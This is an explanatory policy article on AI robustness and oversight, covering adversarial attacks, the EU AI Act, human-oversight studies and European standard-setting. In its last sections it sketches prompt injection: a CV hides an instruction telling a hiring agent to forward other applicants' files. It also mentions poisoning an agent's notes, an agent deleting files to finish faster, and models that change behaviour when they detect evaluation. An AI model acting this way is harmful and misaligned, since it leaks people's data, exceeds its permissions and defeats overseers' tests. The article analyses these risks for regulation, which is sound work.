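# Technical robustness and societal oversight of AI

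## What robustness and societal oversight mean

The robustness of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is its ability to keep performing acceptably when its inputs or surroundings change, whether by accident or through an attack. Societal oversight is the control that people outside the engineering team have over the system. Regulators, courts, auditors and government test institutes check the system, and elected bodies and the public can have it corrected or refuse it. Laws and guidelines on AI commonly call for both robustness and oversight. Engineers work on robustness and measure it with tests, while oversight is a matter of law and politics. Each can help or hinder the other.

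### Accident and attack

*AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a voluntary framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), follows an international standard in defining a robust system as one that can "maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances". NIST adds that the system should also minimize harm to people in settings nobody planned for. A robust system therefore need not be right everywhere. For example, a medical program that reports it cannot read a blurred scan meets the definition better than one that returns a confident guess. Robustness is also different from accuracy, which is closeness to the true answer, and NIST notes that the two can conflict.

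One half of robustness concerns accidental change. A distribution shift occurs when the data a system receives in use differ from the data it was built on because they come from a later time, another place or different equipment. The effect can be large. Epic, an American health-records company, found that its tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, performed well in internal validation, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases, as Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor recount in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*.

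The other half concerns adversarial attacks, which are deliberate attempts to make a system err, leak information or break its rules. Testers can estimate how often accidental failures will happen by collecting more data from the places where the system will run. But an attacker looks for a failure and then repeats it, so a fault that occurs once in a million ordinary inputs may occur every time. *Ethical principles*, the Inter-Parliamentary Union's guidance on parliaments' own use of AI, also distinguishes failures from cyberattacks. It warns that attacks may be hard to detect in time, partly because the inner workings of the algorithms are opaque.

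*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's catalogue of attacks, defines the main kinds. In an evasion attack, the attacker alters the input to a trained model to cause an error; researchers have made vision systems mistake stop signs for speed limit signs. In data poisoning, the attacker adds or changes some of the training data, and the model learns the fault. In model poisoning, the attacker changes the model's parameters, the numbers set during training, for instance through a supplier who ships a tampered component.

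Prompt injection works on language models because they receive trusted instructions and untrusted material in one stream of text. An attacker writes instructions into the material, such as a web page or an e-mail, and the model follows them as if they came from the application's designer. Attacks on confidentiality extract information from a system, such as personal records from the training data or the model's parameters.

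Cryptographers can prove some of their methods secure under stated conditions. No such proofs exist for the machine-learning methods in common use, according to Vassilev and colleagues, and developers adopt many defences simply because they appear to work.

### Why small changes can defeat a model

Part of the difficulty is arithmetic. A linear classifier, one of the simplest models for sorting inputs into two classes, multiplies each feature of the input (such as the brightness of one pixel) by a fixed weight and adds up the products. It answers yes if the total is above zero and no if it is below. For example, a model with 1,000 features, each with a weight of 0.01, might give some input a total of 0.6, which is a fairly clear yes.

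Now an attacker lowers every feature by 0.1. Each feature's contribution to the score falls by only 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, but there are 1,000 features, so the score falls by 1.0, from 0.6 to −0.4, and the decision flips to no. Any reduction of more than 0.06 per feature would have flipped it. Lowering every feature reduces the score the most here because every weight is positive. If some weights were negative, the attacker would raise those features and lower the others, with the same effect. In general, the most the score can change is the size of the shift per feature multiplied by the sum of the weights, ignoring their signs, which here is 0.1 × 10 = 1.0.

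Random noise of the same size barely changes the score. If each feature moves up or down by 0.1 with equal probability, their effects mostly cancel, and the typical change in the score is about 0.03 (0.001 times the square root of 1,000). A tester who tried only random noise would pass this model by a wide margin and learn nothing about the attack.

An accident can have the same effect as an attack, however. A faulty sensor that reads 0.1 too low on every feature would also produce −0.4. In a model with both positive and negative weights, the effects of such a drift would partly cancel out, so an equally harmful accident would take some bad luck, but an attacker who knows the weights can avoid the cancellation. Modern neural networks are not linear, but they also add up many small contributions, so small changes to their inputs can accumulate in the same way.

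### Who oversees, and with what power

Human oversight means that a person is assigned to watch a particular AI system and can override or stop it, such as a doctor who receives alerts from a sepsis tool. The doctor knows the patient, is there when the decision takes effect, and can act within minutes. But when the tool misses a case, as Epic's did, the doctor has no alert to override. Missed cases come to light when someone compares alerts with diagnoses over many patients.

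That comparison falls to institutional oversight, which is carried out by regulators, courts, auditors and government test institutes. These bodies can look across many uses of a system, demand documents and impose penalties. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six arrangements for governing AI and rates accountability under the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as strong, though it stresses that its ratings are one analyst's judgement. The FDA reviews medical devices before sale, publishes summaries of its decisions and keeps a database of adverse events. It can order a recall, change a label or withdraw a device's authorisation. By early 2025, it had authorised more than 1,250 devices containing AI.

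Democratic oversight is control by elected bodies and the public, and it includes the power to refuse a system. A regulator generally applies a law that others wrote and can find a system unsafe under it, but a legislature can also reject a kind of system that works well if it decides the country is better off without it. Legislatures are slow, though, and seldom have the means to test anything, so they depend on other institutions for their facts.

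The history of COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely an American defendant is to reoffend, involves all three layers. A judge can choose to give the score little weight. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the use of COMPAS at sentencing but required written warnings about its limits and barred judges from treating the score as decisive. The court could not verify the method because it was a trade secret. Each state decides whether to use such tools, and Rost reports policies ranging from adoption with validation requirements to outright restriction.

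### Four claims about the relation

The *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), groups robustness with security and safety as one of five principles. The others cover inclusive growth and well-being, human rights and democratic values, transparency, and accountability. The European Union's ethics guidelines likewise include robustness among seven requirements. The OECD describes its Recommendation as the first intergovernmental standard on AI, though it is not legally binding. The Recommendation presents its principles as complementary and meant to be considered as a whole, so strength in one does not excuse failure in another.

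NIST agrees, and gives a highly secure but unfair system as an example of an undesirable one. But no such list settles conflicts between the properties it names. NIST concedes that analysis can show how large a trade-off is but not how to resolve it, which depends on the values at stake.

A stronger claim is that oversight requires robustness, because nobody can hold a system to rules if an outsider can manipulate it. Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025) support a version of this claim in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*. They count security among the capacities that governance needs, alongside assessment, access and verification. They argue that if developers could build models that resist malicious modification, governments would have another option for preventing misuse.

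A regulator who approves a system infers its behaviour in use from its behaviour in tests. Distribution shift makes that inference less reliable, and a prompt injection can invalidate it. Failures can also prevent traceability, as the IPU points out, and then nobody can reconstruct what happened. According to Rost, recent models detect that they are being evaluated and adjust their behaviour, a newer problem that even full access to their parameters and training logs does not solve.

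These are reasons not to approve a fragile system, but a legislature can still ban one, perhaps because it is easy to fool. Robustness is therefore a precondition only for permitting a system under rules, which is a narrower claim than the usual one.

Robustness may also depend on oversight, because outsiders find flaws that developers miss. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, an essay by Kapoor and Narayanan, cites evidence for this from computer security. Worms that spread through networks once caused billions of dollars of damage. The remedies included bug bounties (payments to people who report flaws), automated testing and better patching. Anyone, including attackers, could download programs that automatically search for vulnerabilities for free, but defenders had an advantage in using them because they had deeper access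 to the systems being tested.

COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, is a similar case outside computer security. Journalists at ProPublica found that it was nearly twice as likely to falsely flag Black defendants as high-risk as it was white defendants. Two researchers found that its predictions were only marginally better than those of untrained volunteers. The first finding concerns fairness and the second accuracy, and neither required the developer to disclose its formula.

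Outsiders who want to test for attacks usually need more access than that, but the same access can help attackers. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that broad access to some AI systems may conflict with keeping them secure. In the linear example, anyone who can read the weights can find the worst direction. Even when testers find a flaw, it gets repaired only if the developer wants to fix it or some institution can insist. These problems leave a weaker claim, that outside testing improves robustness when someone chooses well who gets access and someone has to act on the results.

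The last claim is that technical fixes can displace the question of whether a system should exist. *How AI Fails Us* (Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues, 2021) argues that the dominant vision of AI, large autonomous systems that outperform people, tends to concentrate power and decision-making in an engineering elite. Reuel and colleagues, whose subject is technical tools, warn against "techno-solutionism", which means relying on technical fixes for problems that are often about values. They list a lack of democratic oversight among its dangers.

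COMPAS is an example of how this can happen. Its developer could answer some criticisms by improving the predictions and evening out the error rates, but neither change would settle whether a court should sentence people partly on a forecast of what they may do. NIST leaves room for that question by making everyone involved jointly responsible for determining whether AI is an appropriate or necessary tool in the first place. But that responsibility is weaker than a power to refuse the tool, which a voluntary framework cannot give them. Reuel and colleagues still expect technical progress to help governance on balance. The warning is compatible with that view, because it concerns which questions come first and who gets to ask them.

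### Societal resilience

Another argument is that no model will be robust enough and that society should prepare for failures and misuse. Kapoor and Narayanan define resilience as the capacity of a system to withstand and adapt to harm, where the system includes hospitals, power grids and government agencies. NIST uses a narrower engineering sense, in which an AI system is resilient if it returns to normal function after an unexpected adverse event.

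*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) sorts opinion about AI by how seriously people take its power to transform society and how seriously they take the bottlenecks that slow its effects, such as regulation, professional norms and organisational inertia. People who take only the power seriously expect superintelligence to remove the bottlenecks. The paper places many AI chief executives in this group, along with some of the industry's strongest critics, who see slowing the technology as the main way to keep society safe. People who take only the bottlenecks seriously want technology to fit existing institutions, which they treat as fixed.

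Kapoor and colleagues take both seriously, a position they call a sparsely populated quadrant and claim for their new research organisation, STABL. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to stay widely available, so they see alignment (making a model pursue the aims its developers intend) as only one defence in a broad portfolio. Resilience is the most neglected of the other defences, and they want it at the centre.

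The essay on government intervention argues against nonproliferation, the attempt to keep dangerous capabilities out of most hands. Nonproliferation partly worked for nuclear weapons because they require enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. AI has no similar physical bottleneck, the techniques are well known, and models that anyone can download are only months behind the best ones. Nonproliferation also relies on a single chokepoint, so the defence fails everywhere once somebody gets past it.

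Kapoor and Narayanan would put the effort into defending against the later stages of an attack. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon with a chatbot's help must still obtain materials, equipment and practical skill, so governments can screen orders for synthetic biology and track dangerous substances. Against cyberattacks, they would extend red-teaming, the practice of testing a system by trying to make it fail, to schools, hospitals and small businesses that cannot now afford it. These measures help whether or not the attacker used AI.

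The writer Derek Thompson, to whom the essay replies, thinks this is not enough. He argues that AI develops dangerous abilities that even its developers do not foresee, so governments may have to keep some products off the market. Much of the disagreement is about how much time a restriction gains. Kapoor and Narayanan say a few months at most, although they accept that a delay can help defenders prepare and that the transition will not be smooth.

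They also concede that resilience needs money, legislation and co-operation among many agencies, and that the US federal government has a poor record on all three. This is a serious concession, because better defences for schools and power grids offer no protection until they are in place. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, warn that AI adoption in American critical infrastructure is outpacing the ability to guard against the risks.

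*AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* (Woollaston, 2026) reports that the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI's nonprofit parent, has committed $25 billion to what the foundation calls societal resilience. This spending may be useful, but it is not democratic oversight, because a private foundation chooses what to protect.

The resilience position gives regulators and outside experts more to do and relies less on the robustness of any single model, but it offers less support for refusing a technology. Kapoor and colleagues cite resistance to self-driving cars, which they describe as safer than human drivers, as a case where defending the status quo impedes progress. That may be right on safety alone, but a city could have other reasons to keep the cars out, and the resilience position offers little guidance on who should weigh them.

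### Four questions for every case

Rost asks the same six questions, drawn from political theory, about every arrangement in the comparison, so that a critic can trace a disagreement to a particular fact. Laws, standards and deployments can be compared on both robustness and oversight with four simpler questions.

1. Protected against what? "Robust" means little without a named threat. The linear classifier above withstands random noise and fails against a shift of the same size in the worst direction. A system may also be secure against intruders while its own operator uses it to do harm.

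2. Who sets the level? No system is perfectly robust, so somebody decides how much failure is acceptable. Vassilev and colleagues decline to recommend a level, because it depends so heavily on the application. The decision then falls to a developer, a standards committee, a regulator or a legislature, and sometimes to whoever happens to write the test.

3. Who sees the evidence? Test results may stay with the developer, go to a regulator in confidence or reach the public. The FDA publishes summaries of its decisions on medical devices. With COMPAS, defendants cannot inspect the program that contributes to their sentences.

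4. Who can say no? An operator can reject a single output, a regulator can take a product off the market, and an elected body can rule out a whole use. It matters too whether those who hold the power can judge what is in front of them. The Wisconsin court could have barred COMPAS from sentencing, and it let the program stay, with warnings, without having been able to check how it worked.

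## The European Union: robustness as an ethical principle and a legal duty

The European Union made robustness an ethical principle in voluntary guidelines in 2019 and a legal duty in the AI Act in 2024. The High-Level Expert Group on AI, appointed by the European Commission, wrote the guidelines and received more than 500 comments on its first draft. The group wanted AI to be lawful, ethical and robust. According to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), robustness has a technical side and also depends on a system's social environment.

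### The 2019 guidelines

Technical robustness and safety is one of seven requirements in the guidelines. The other six are human oversight, privacy and data handling, transparency, fairness, accountability, and the wellbeing of society and the environment. Inside Privacy's *EU High-Level Working Group Publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* lists the parts of each.

Technical robustness has four parts. The first is resilience to attacks such as hacking and data poisoning. The second is a fallback plan for when something goes wrong, such as switching to simple fixed rules or waiting for a human operator. The third is accuracy. The fourth is reliability and reproducibility, which mean that the system works properly across a range of inputs and behaves the same way when someone repeats a test under the same conditions. PANELFIT's *Technical robustness and safety* quotes the group's reason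 for robustness, which is to prevent harm. The group wanted systems to behave as intended even when their surroundings change or "other agents (human and artificial)" act against them.

Under the OECD's shorter robustness principle, from the same year, systems should function appropriately in normal use, foreseeable misuse and "other adverse conditions" without posing unreasonable risks. A 2024 revision added that people should be able to override, repair or decommission a system that risks causing undue harm. The OECD thus includes the power to stop a system in its robustness principle, while the EU group made human oversight a separate requirement.

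The group accepted that its principles can conflict. Its example was predictive policing, which may prevent harm by reducing crime but restricts people's autonomy through surveillance. Developers should identify such conflicts, document how they resolved them and remain accountable for the choice. If no ethically acceptable trade-off exists, they should not go ahead with the system in that form. Some rights, such as human dignity, cannot be traded off, although *European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019), a blogger's summary, points out that the group never listed which ones. The group's guidelines go further than NIST's framework, under which trade-offs depend on the values at stake, because they give developers a reason not to proceed, though developers themselves decide whether that reason applies.

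Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher who sat on the group, publicly accused it of "ethics washing" when the guidelines came out, meaning that industry cultivates ethical debate to delay binding law. He had helped draft a list of red lines, uses of AI that Europe should never permit, including lethal autonomous weapons and state scoring of citizens. The final text treated them as matters of concern and prohibited nothing. He nevertheless granted that the guidelines were the best of their kind in the world.

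The AI Act is a better reply to the charge than that concession, because it shows that the guidelines did not prevent legislation. The Act now bans nine practices outright, including social scoring, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*. The red line on weapons did not become law there because the Act excludes military systems. Robustness moved into the Act almost part by part, while the requirement on societal and environmental wellbeing went largely to voluntary codes of conduct. The requirements that engineers can test therefore gained more legal force than the one that concerns society as a whole.

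### What a provider must do before selling

The Act's main technical duties apply to high-risk AI systems. Some of these are products, or safety components of products, that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices. Others, such as recruitment software that sorts CVs, serve purposes listed in Annex III, which covers areas including education, credit and employment. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, the duties for Annex III systems begin on 2 December 2027.

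Suppose a company sells a program that scores job applicants from their CVs, and a city council and a supermarket chain both buy it. Under the Act, the company is the provider, and the council and the chain are deployers.

The company starts with risk management under Article 9. It must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse, and then reduce them. It must repeat this process for as long as the product is in use. One risk is that the program might lower the scores of people who took years off to raise children. It might also misread CVs in a layout that became popular after training, which would be a distribution shift, or an applicant might hide instructions in the file. The company has to test the program against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" set beforehand. For instance, it could require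 that no more than 2 CVs in 100 change score by more than five points when only the layout changes.

Some risk will remain, and the article requires that it "is judged to be acceptable". It does not specify who decides this, but initially the company does. The article also calls for an "appropriate balance" among the Act's technical requirements, which leaves the company to settle the conflicts that the 2019 guidelines described. It covers only risks that the company can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. Risk management cannot address the objection that nobody should rank job applicants by machine. The legislature can address such objections by banning a use, as it did with emotion recognition in workplaces.

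Article 14 requires the company to design the program so that people can effectively oversee it. The council's recruiter must be able to understand what the program can and cannot do, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its scores, disregard them, and stop it. The design must also help the recruiter stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's output. Article 26 requires the council and the chain to choose overseers with the necessary "competence, training and authority" and to support them.

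Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to maintain it throughout their lifecycle. To withstand accidents, they must be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies". Backup or fail-safe plans, similar to the fallback plans in the 2019 guidelines, are one way to do this. If a system continues to learn after it is sold, the provider must guard against feedback loops, in which biased outputs become the data for later decisions. This could happen if a hiring program learned from its own shortlists.

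Against attackers, systems must be resilient to "attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance". Where appropriate, the provider's measures must address the following:

- Data poisoning, such as planting false hiring records in the training data.
- Model poisoning, such as tampering with a language model that the company obtained elsewhere.
- Adversarial examples, also called model evasion, such as a CV that an applicant has worded to trick the scoring.
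- Confidentiality attacks, such as extracting past applicants' personal details.
- Model flaws, a catch-all for weaknesses in the model itself.

The European list is close to NIST's classification of attacks, but it is part of a legal duty, whereas NIST's guidance is voluntary.

The company must then show that it complies. Under Article 43, nearly all Annex III systems, including recruitment tools, go through "internal control", which involves no outside assessor. As Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* sets out, the provider checks its own quality management, technical documentation and design process. The exception is biometric systems, whose providers need a notified body (an independent organisation designated to assess products) unless they have fully applied harmonised standards (European technical standards for meeting the law's requirements).

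This differs considerably from the treatment of American medical devices, which the FDA reviews before sale. A defender of internal control could answer that few notified bodies have AI expertise and that outside assessment of every recruitment tool would be slow. Under the Act, the arrangement is provisional, because the Commission may bring other Annex III systems under outside assessment, taking into account how well internal control works and whether notified bodies have the capacity.

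### What happens once the system is in use

Under Article 27, the council must assess how the program could affect fundamental rights before using it. It must describe how and how often it will use the program, who is likely to be affected, what could harm them, how people will oversee the program, and what applicants can do if something goes wrong. The supermarket chain is exempt because the duty applies only to public bodies, private companies that provide public services such as education, healthcare and housing (Recital 96), and deployers of certain credit and insurance systems. Two people with the same CV and the same score may therefore get different protection because one applied to a council and the other to a supermarket.

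The council sends its results to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, and enters a summary in an EU database. It does not need the authority's approval, and the article does not oblige it to consult applicants. The assessment can still matter, because the council has to write down a justification that others can later use against it.

Market surveillance authorities have much better access than the public. Under Article 74, providers must let them see all the documentation and the training, validation and testing data that are relevant and necessary to their work. The authorities can also obtain source code, but only if they need it to assess compliance and other checks were insufficient. They must keep what they obtain confidential. A rejected applicant can complain to the authority and ask the employer to explain the program's role in the decision,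 but cannot inspect the test results.

If complaints suggest that the program marks down older applicants, Article 79 lets the authority evaluate it and order the company to correct it, withdraw it from sale or recall it within 15 working days at most. If the company does too little, the authority can restrict or ban the program on its national market, subject to objections from other countries or the Commission. Under Article 82, an authority can also demand action against a high-risk system that meets every requirement but still endangers health, safety, fundamental rights or other public interests. The authority can therefore overrule the company's judgement of acceptable risk, which answers part of the complaint about internal control.

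Equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights have a smaller role. They can see documents, and if these do not settle whether someone broke the law, they can ask the market surveillance authority to organise tests of the system. Before the Omnibus, *Article 77* let them request documents under the Act directly, and they only had to inform the market surveillance authority. They now have to go through that authority, which must respond without undue delay. The European Parliament and Council describe this as a clarification and preserve any direct powers the bodies have under other laws, but the change adds an intermediary for bodies without such powers.

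The EU has around 2,000 of these authorities, plus 208 bodies for fundamental rights, according to a count by the law firm CMS (*There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*). Few of them are likely to have much experience of attacking a machine-learning model. The Omnibus concentrates some of the work in the Commission's AI Office, which will supervise most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. If a chatbot maker sold the CV program, for example, the office would generally be in charge. The office must publish its decisions on violations and name the parties.

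### The meaning of an appropriate level

No single number could define an "appropriate level" for both a surgical robot and a CV program. *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* therefore looks for criteria for adjusting controls such as robustness and human oversight to the risk. The Act also does not clearly define accuracy, robustness or cybersecurity, as *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, an engineering guide to the article, notes. The Commission must encourage benchmarks and methods of measurement, and harmonised standards are supposed to supply detail. Until they do, the provider decides which changes to test, how large they should be and how many failures to tolerate.

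The law requires providers to declare in the instructions for use their systems' accuracy levels and the metrics behind them. This makes performance easier to compare, but choosing a metric involves deciding whose losses count.

Assume that 1,000 people apply for jobs at the council and that 100 of them are suitable. The program shortlists everyone above a cut-off score, which the company can set high or low. The results might look like this:

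| Setting | Suitable people shortlisted | Unsuitable people shortlisted | Correct decisions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High cut-off | 60 | 40 | 60 + 860 | 92% |
| Low cut-off | 90 | 130 | 90 + 770 | 86% |
| Reject everyone | 0 | 0 | 0 + 900 | 90% |

The high cut-off has the best accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, and even rejecting everyone is more accurate than using the low cut-off. The low cut-off has better recall, the share of suitable people whom the program finds, at 90% compared with 60%. The high cut-off wrongly rejects 40 suitable people and gives the recruiter 40 unsuitable CVs to read, while the low cut-off wrongly rejects 10 and gives the recruiter 130. Lowering the cut-off therefore prevents 30 wrongful rejections but adds 90 unsuitable CVs. It is worth doing if one wrongful rejection is more than three times as bad as reading one unsuitable CV.

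No test can determine that ratio. The employer has to read the applications, while most of the harm from rejection falls on applicants, so they will probably disagree about it. The 92% figure would also be the same if all 40 rejected people were women. And somebody had to decide what "suitable" means before the figure could be calculated, perhaps by treating past hiring decisions as correct. Article 15 requires the provider to report the outcome of these choices but gives applicants no part in making them.

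The EU can write a much more specific robustness duty than the general one for high-risk systems. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has banned AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A general image generator falls under the ban if such output is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. The European Parliament and Council add that the safeguards must take account of foreseeable attempts to get round them without significant technical modification. Deciding whether safeguards are "reasonable and adequate" still takes judgement, but the legislature has named the harm and described the attacker, and a provider that fails to meet the duty may not sell the system.

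### Where the list of attacks falls short

The list in Article 15 dates from a time when most AI systems took an input and returned an answer. An AI agent, by contrast, carries out a task in several steps and uses tools such as e-mail or a calendar. The company might, for example, upgrade its CV program to an agent that writes to applicants and books interviews. In an attack called prompt injection, someone could then submit a CV with a hidden instruction to forward the other applicants' files to an outside address, and the agent might follow it.

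A lawyer could easily place the attack on the list. The CV resembles an adversarial example because it is an input that makes the model err, and the leak makes the attack a confidentiality attack as well. But those categories direct an engineer's attention to the model, while the harm from the hidden instruction depends mainly on what the agent has permission to do. If the agent could not send files to new addresses, the same error would do little harm. A provider could test the model's answers against every item on the list without examining the agent's permissions.

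Agents also keep notes between tasks. An attacker who plants a false instruction in those notes can influence later decisions without touching the training data, so "data poisoning" as the article defines it does not quite describe the attack. And an agent may do damage without an attacker, for example by deleting files to finish a task faster. The cybersecurity duty concerns unauthorised third parties, so the provider would have to deal with this failure under the duty to withstand errors and faults, which the article describes in much vaguer terms.

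The law still covers agents. The list is open-ended, and the general duty to resist manipulation of a system's "use, outputs or performance" is broad enough to cover most attacks on them. But Article 15 does not specify which tests a company should run on an agent, and an authority that wants to prove those tests inadequate can rely only on the general duty.

### Can a human overseer correct the system?

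Article 14 treats human oversight as a remedy for risks that remain despite the other requirements. Johannes Walter, an economic researcher quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, says too many people see human oversight "as a panacea" and stop worrying once a person is watching.

The legal and policy scholar Ben Green makes the best-known case against this confidence in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green surveyed 41 policies that call for human oversight and compared them with research on how people use algorithms. People often fail to correct an algorithm's errors, and when they override it, they are often wrong. Green argues that the policies therefore give governments a reason to adopt faulty algorithms, and that the blame can fall on the overseer when something goes wrong.

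Two experiments on hiring from 2025 support the first part of the argument. For *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, the Commission's Joint Research Centre recruited 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany and gave them AI recommendations for hiring or lending decisions. They were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as one built to be fair, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. Decisions made with the fair system showed less gender bias, but the participants' own prejudices still affected them. In interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and the study concluded that they needed guidance on when to override a recommendation.

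Wilson, Sim and colleagues, in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people to screen CVs for 16 occupations with the help of simulated AI. Without AI, or with AI that had no racial preference, people chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, people chose that group's candidates up to 90% of the time. Some followed the bias even when they thought little of the recommendations. The participants were not filling real jobs, and recruiters who have to work with the people they hire may take more care, but the European experiment, which tested professionals, gives some reason to doubt this.

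However, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) found that workers at an American child-welfare hotline were less likely to follow a risk-scoring tool's recommendation when a technical fault had made the score wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. The workers had other information about each family, which probably helped them notice when a score made no sense.

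A recruiter who can read the CV as well as the score might well notice when a program gives an excellent candidate 5 out of 100. Discrimination is harder to notice. If the program takes three points off every woman's score, each score will look plausible, and the pattern will appear only when someone compares hundreds of scores, as with the cases that Epic's sepsis tool missed. The experiments therefore suggest that human oversight is still useful for catching large, visible errors, but that something else has to deal with small, systematic ones.

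Green would replace reliance on human oversight with institutional oversight. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that under this proposal an institution would justify and evaluate a system before it goes to democratic review and approval, in which the public would have a say. A government body would have to justify using an algorithm and produce evidence that its overseers can do what it expects of them before adopting it.

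Under the AI Act, the council must describe its oversight measures in its fundamental rights assessment, but Article 27 does not require evidence that they work. Nobody has to approve the use beforehand, though an authority can intervene later. The Act can also be read more strictly. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a system "effectively", and Article 9 requires testing to ensure compliance with all the technical requirements, including human oversight. On that reading, the company would have to test recruiters and the program together, with deliberate errors among the scores, and measure how many errors the recruiters catch. The Act does not clearly require such a test, but an authority could reasonably ask why a provider had not run one.

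### The timetable after the Digital Omnibus

The high-risk duties were originally due to apply on 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and on 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. They will now apply on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. The European Parliament and Council said they postponed the dates because standards and national authorities were not ready in time. They also removed machinery from the Act's direct technical duties. The EU's machinery law will cover AI in machines instead, and the Commission must update that law to give a consistent level of protection.

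Sources differ on when the EU adopted the change. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, gives 29 May 2026. The Official Journal records that Parliament adopted its position on 16 June and the Council followed on 29 June. The regulation is dated 8 July, was published in the Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says that Brussels only gained time. Raposo objects that the Act requires too much of high-risk systems, and the Omnibus does leave the core duties on risk management, human oversight and robustness in place. For some systems, however, the extra time amounts to an exemption. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is subject to them only if its design later changes significantly.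 Selling one unit before the deadline extends this exemption to later units of the same type and model.

The CV company could therefore sell its program to the supermarket chain in November 2027 and keep selling the same version to other shops for years without meeting the high-risk requirements. The version for the council would have to comply by 2 August 2030, because the Act sets a final date for systems intended for public authorities. The Act thus gives companies an incentive to leave old models unchanged, which is odd for a law about robustness. As applicants and their CVs change, an old model will fit them less and less well, but a company that redesigns it to keep up may have to meet all the high-risk requirements.

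## Who writes Europe's AI cybersecurity standard

The AI Act requires high-risk systems to resist attacks to an "appropriate" level, and harmonised standards are supposed to explain what that involves. A joint committee of two private organisations is drafting the cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282. A provider that follows the finished version can expect authorities to accept that it meets the Act's cybersecurity requirement, so the drafters will decide much of what the legislature left open.

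### From request to legal effect

The EU has regulated products this way since 1985, when a reform known as the New Approach limited legislation to essential requirements and left the technical details to standards. The European Commission described a seven-stage procedure for AI in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

1. The Commission requests a standard. In May 2023 it asked CEN and CENELEC, whose members are the national standards bodies of 34 countries, some of them outside the EU. It amended the request in 2025, once the Act was law.
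2. Experts write a draft in JTC 21, a joint committee that CEN and CENELEC set up in 2021. Seven Commission officials follow the work and advise on the law, but they do not draft or vote.
3. The draft goes to public enquiry. National bodies have 12 weeks to vote and comment, as Smith explains in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. Partner organisations, such as trade unions and consumer groups, can also comment.
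4. The national bodies normally hold a second, formal vote.
5. The Commission reviews the finished standard against the Act.
6. If the Commission is satisfied, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal. A product that follows the standard then enjoys a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities take it to meet the requirements the standard covers.
7. The European Parliament or a member state can object to a cited standard. The Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

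The presumption extends only to the requirements that the standard covers, and an authority can still act against a compliant system that endangers people. But most providers of high-risk systems assess their own systems, so a company could check its product against the standard and start selling it without outside review. The elected Parliament can object only at the last stage, and the Commission rules on the objection.

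### Late standards and a shortcut

The Commission wanted the AI standards in 2025. The cybersecurity draft was due to go to enquiry on 27 August 2025, according to iTeh Standards' catalogue entry, *prEN 18282*. It was sent on 7 May 2026, more than eight months late. In November 2025 the Commission was already pressing JTC 21 for the "long-overdue standards", according to CEN and CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act*.

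A dispute over an international standard caused some of the delay. *Bias baked in*, an investigation by the lobbying watchdog Corporate Europe Observatory, quotes an anonymous committee member who said large American technology companies pushed for ISO/IEC 42001 as the European standard for quality management. JTC 21's chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, objected that it deals with an organisation and its processes, whereas the Act deals with products. The dispute held up work on quality management for more than a year, and the Commission eventually ruled the international standard unsuitable.

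In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC (2025) announced a shortcut, which they called "an exceptional and temporary measure". If a draft wins the vote at the enquiry stage, they skip the formal vote and publish it, and JTC 21 deals with the comments in the next version. Their technical board also approved small drafting groups, as ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported. (ETUC is the European Trade Union Confederation.)

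The shortcut saves time but weakens the stage most open to outsiders. Even if a hospital points out during the enquiry that a test is too weak, that test can still go into the version the Commission considers for citation. National bodies can stop this by voting against the draft, but a hospital has no vote of its own.

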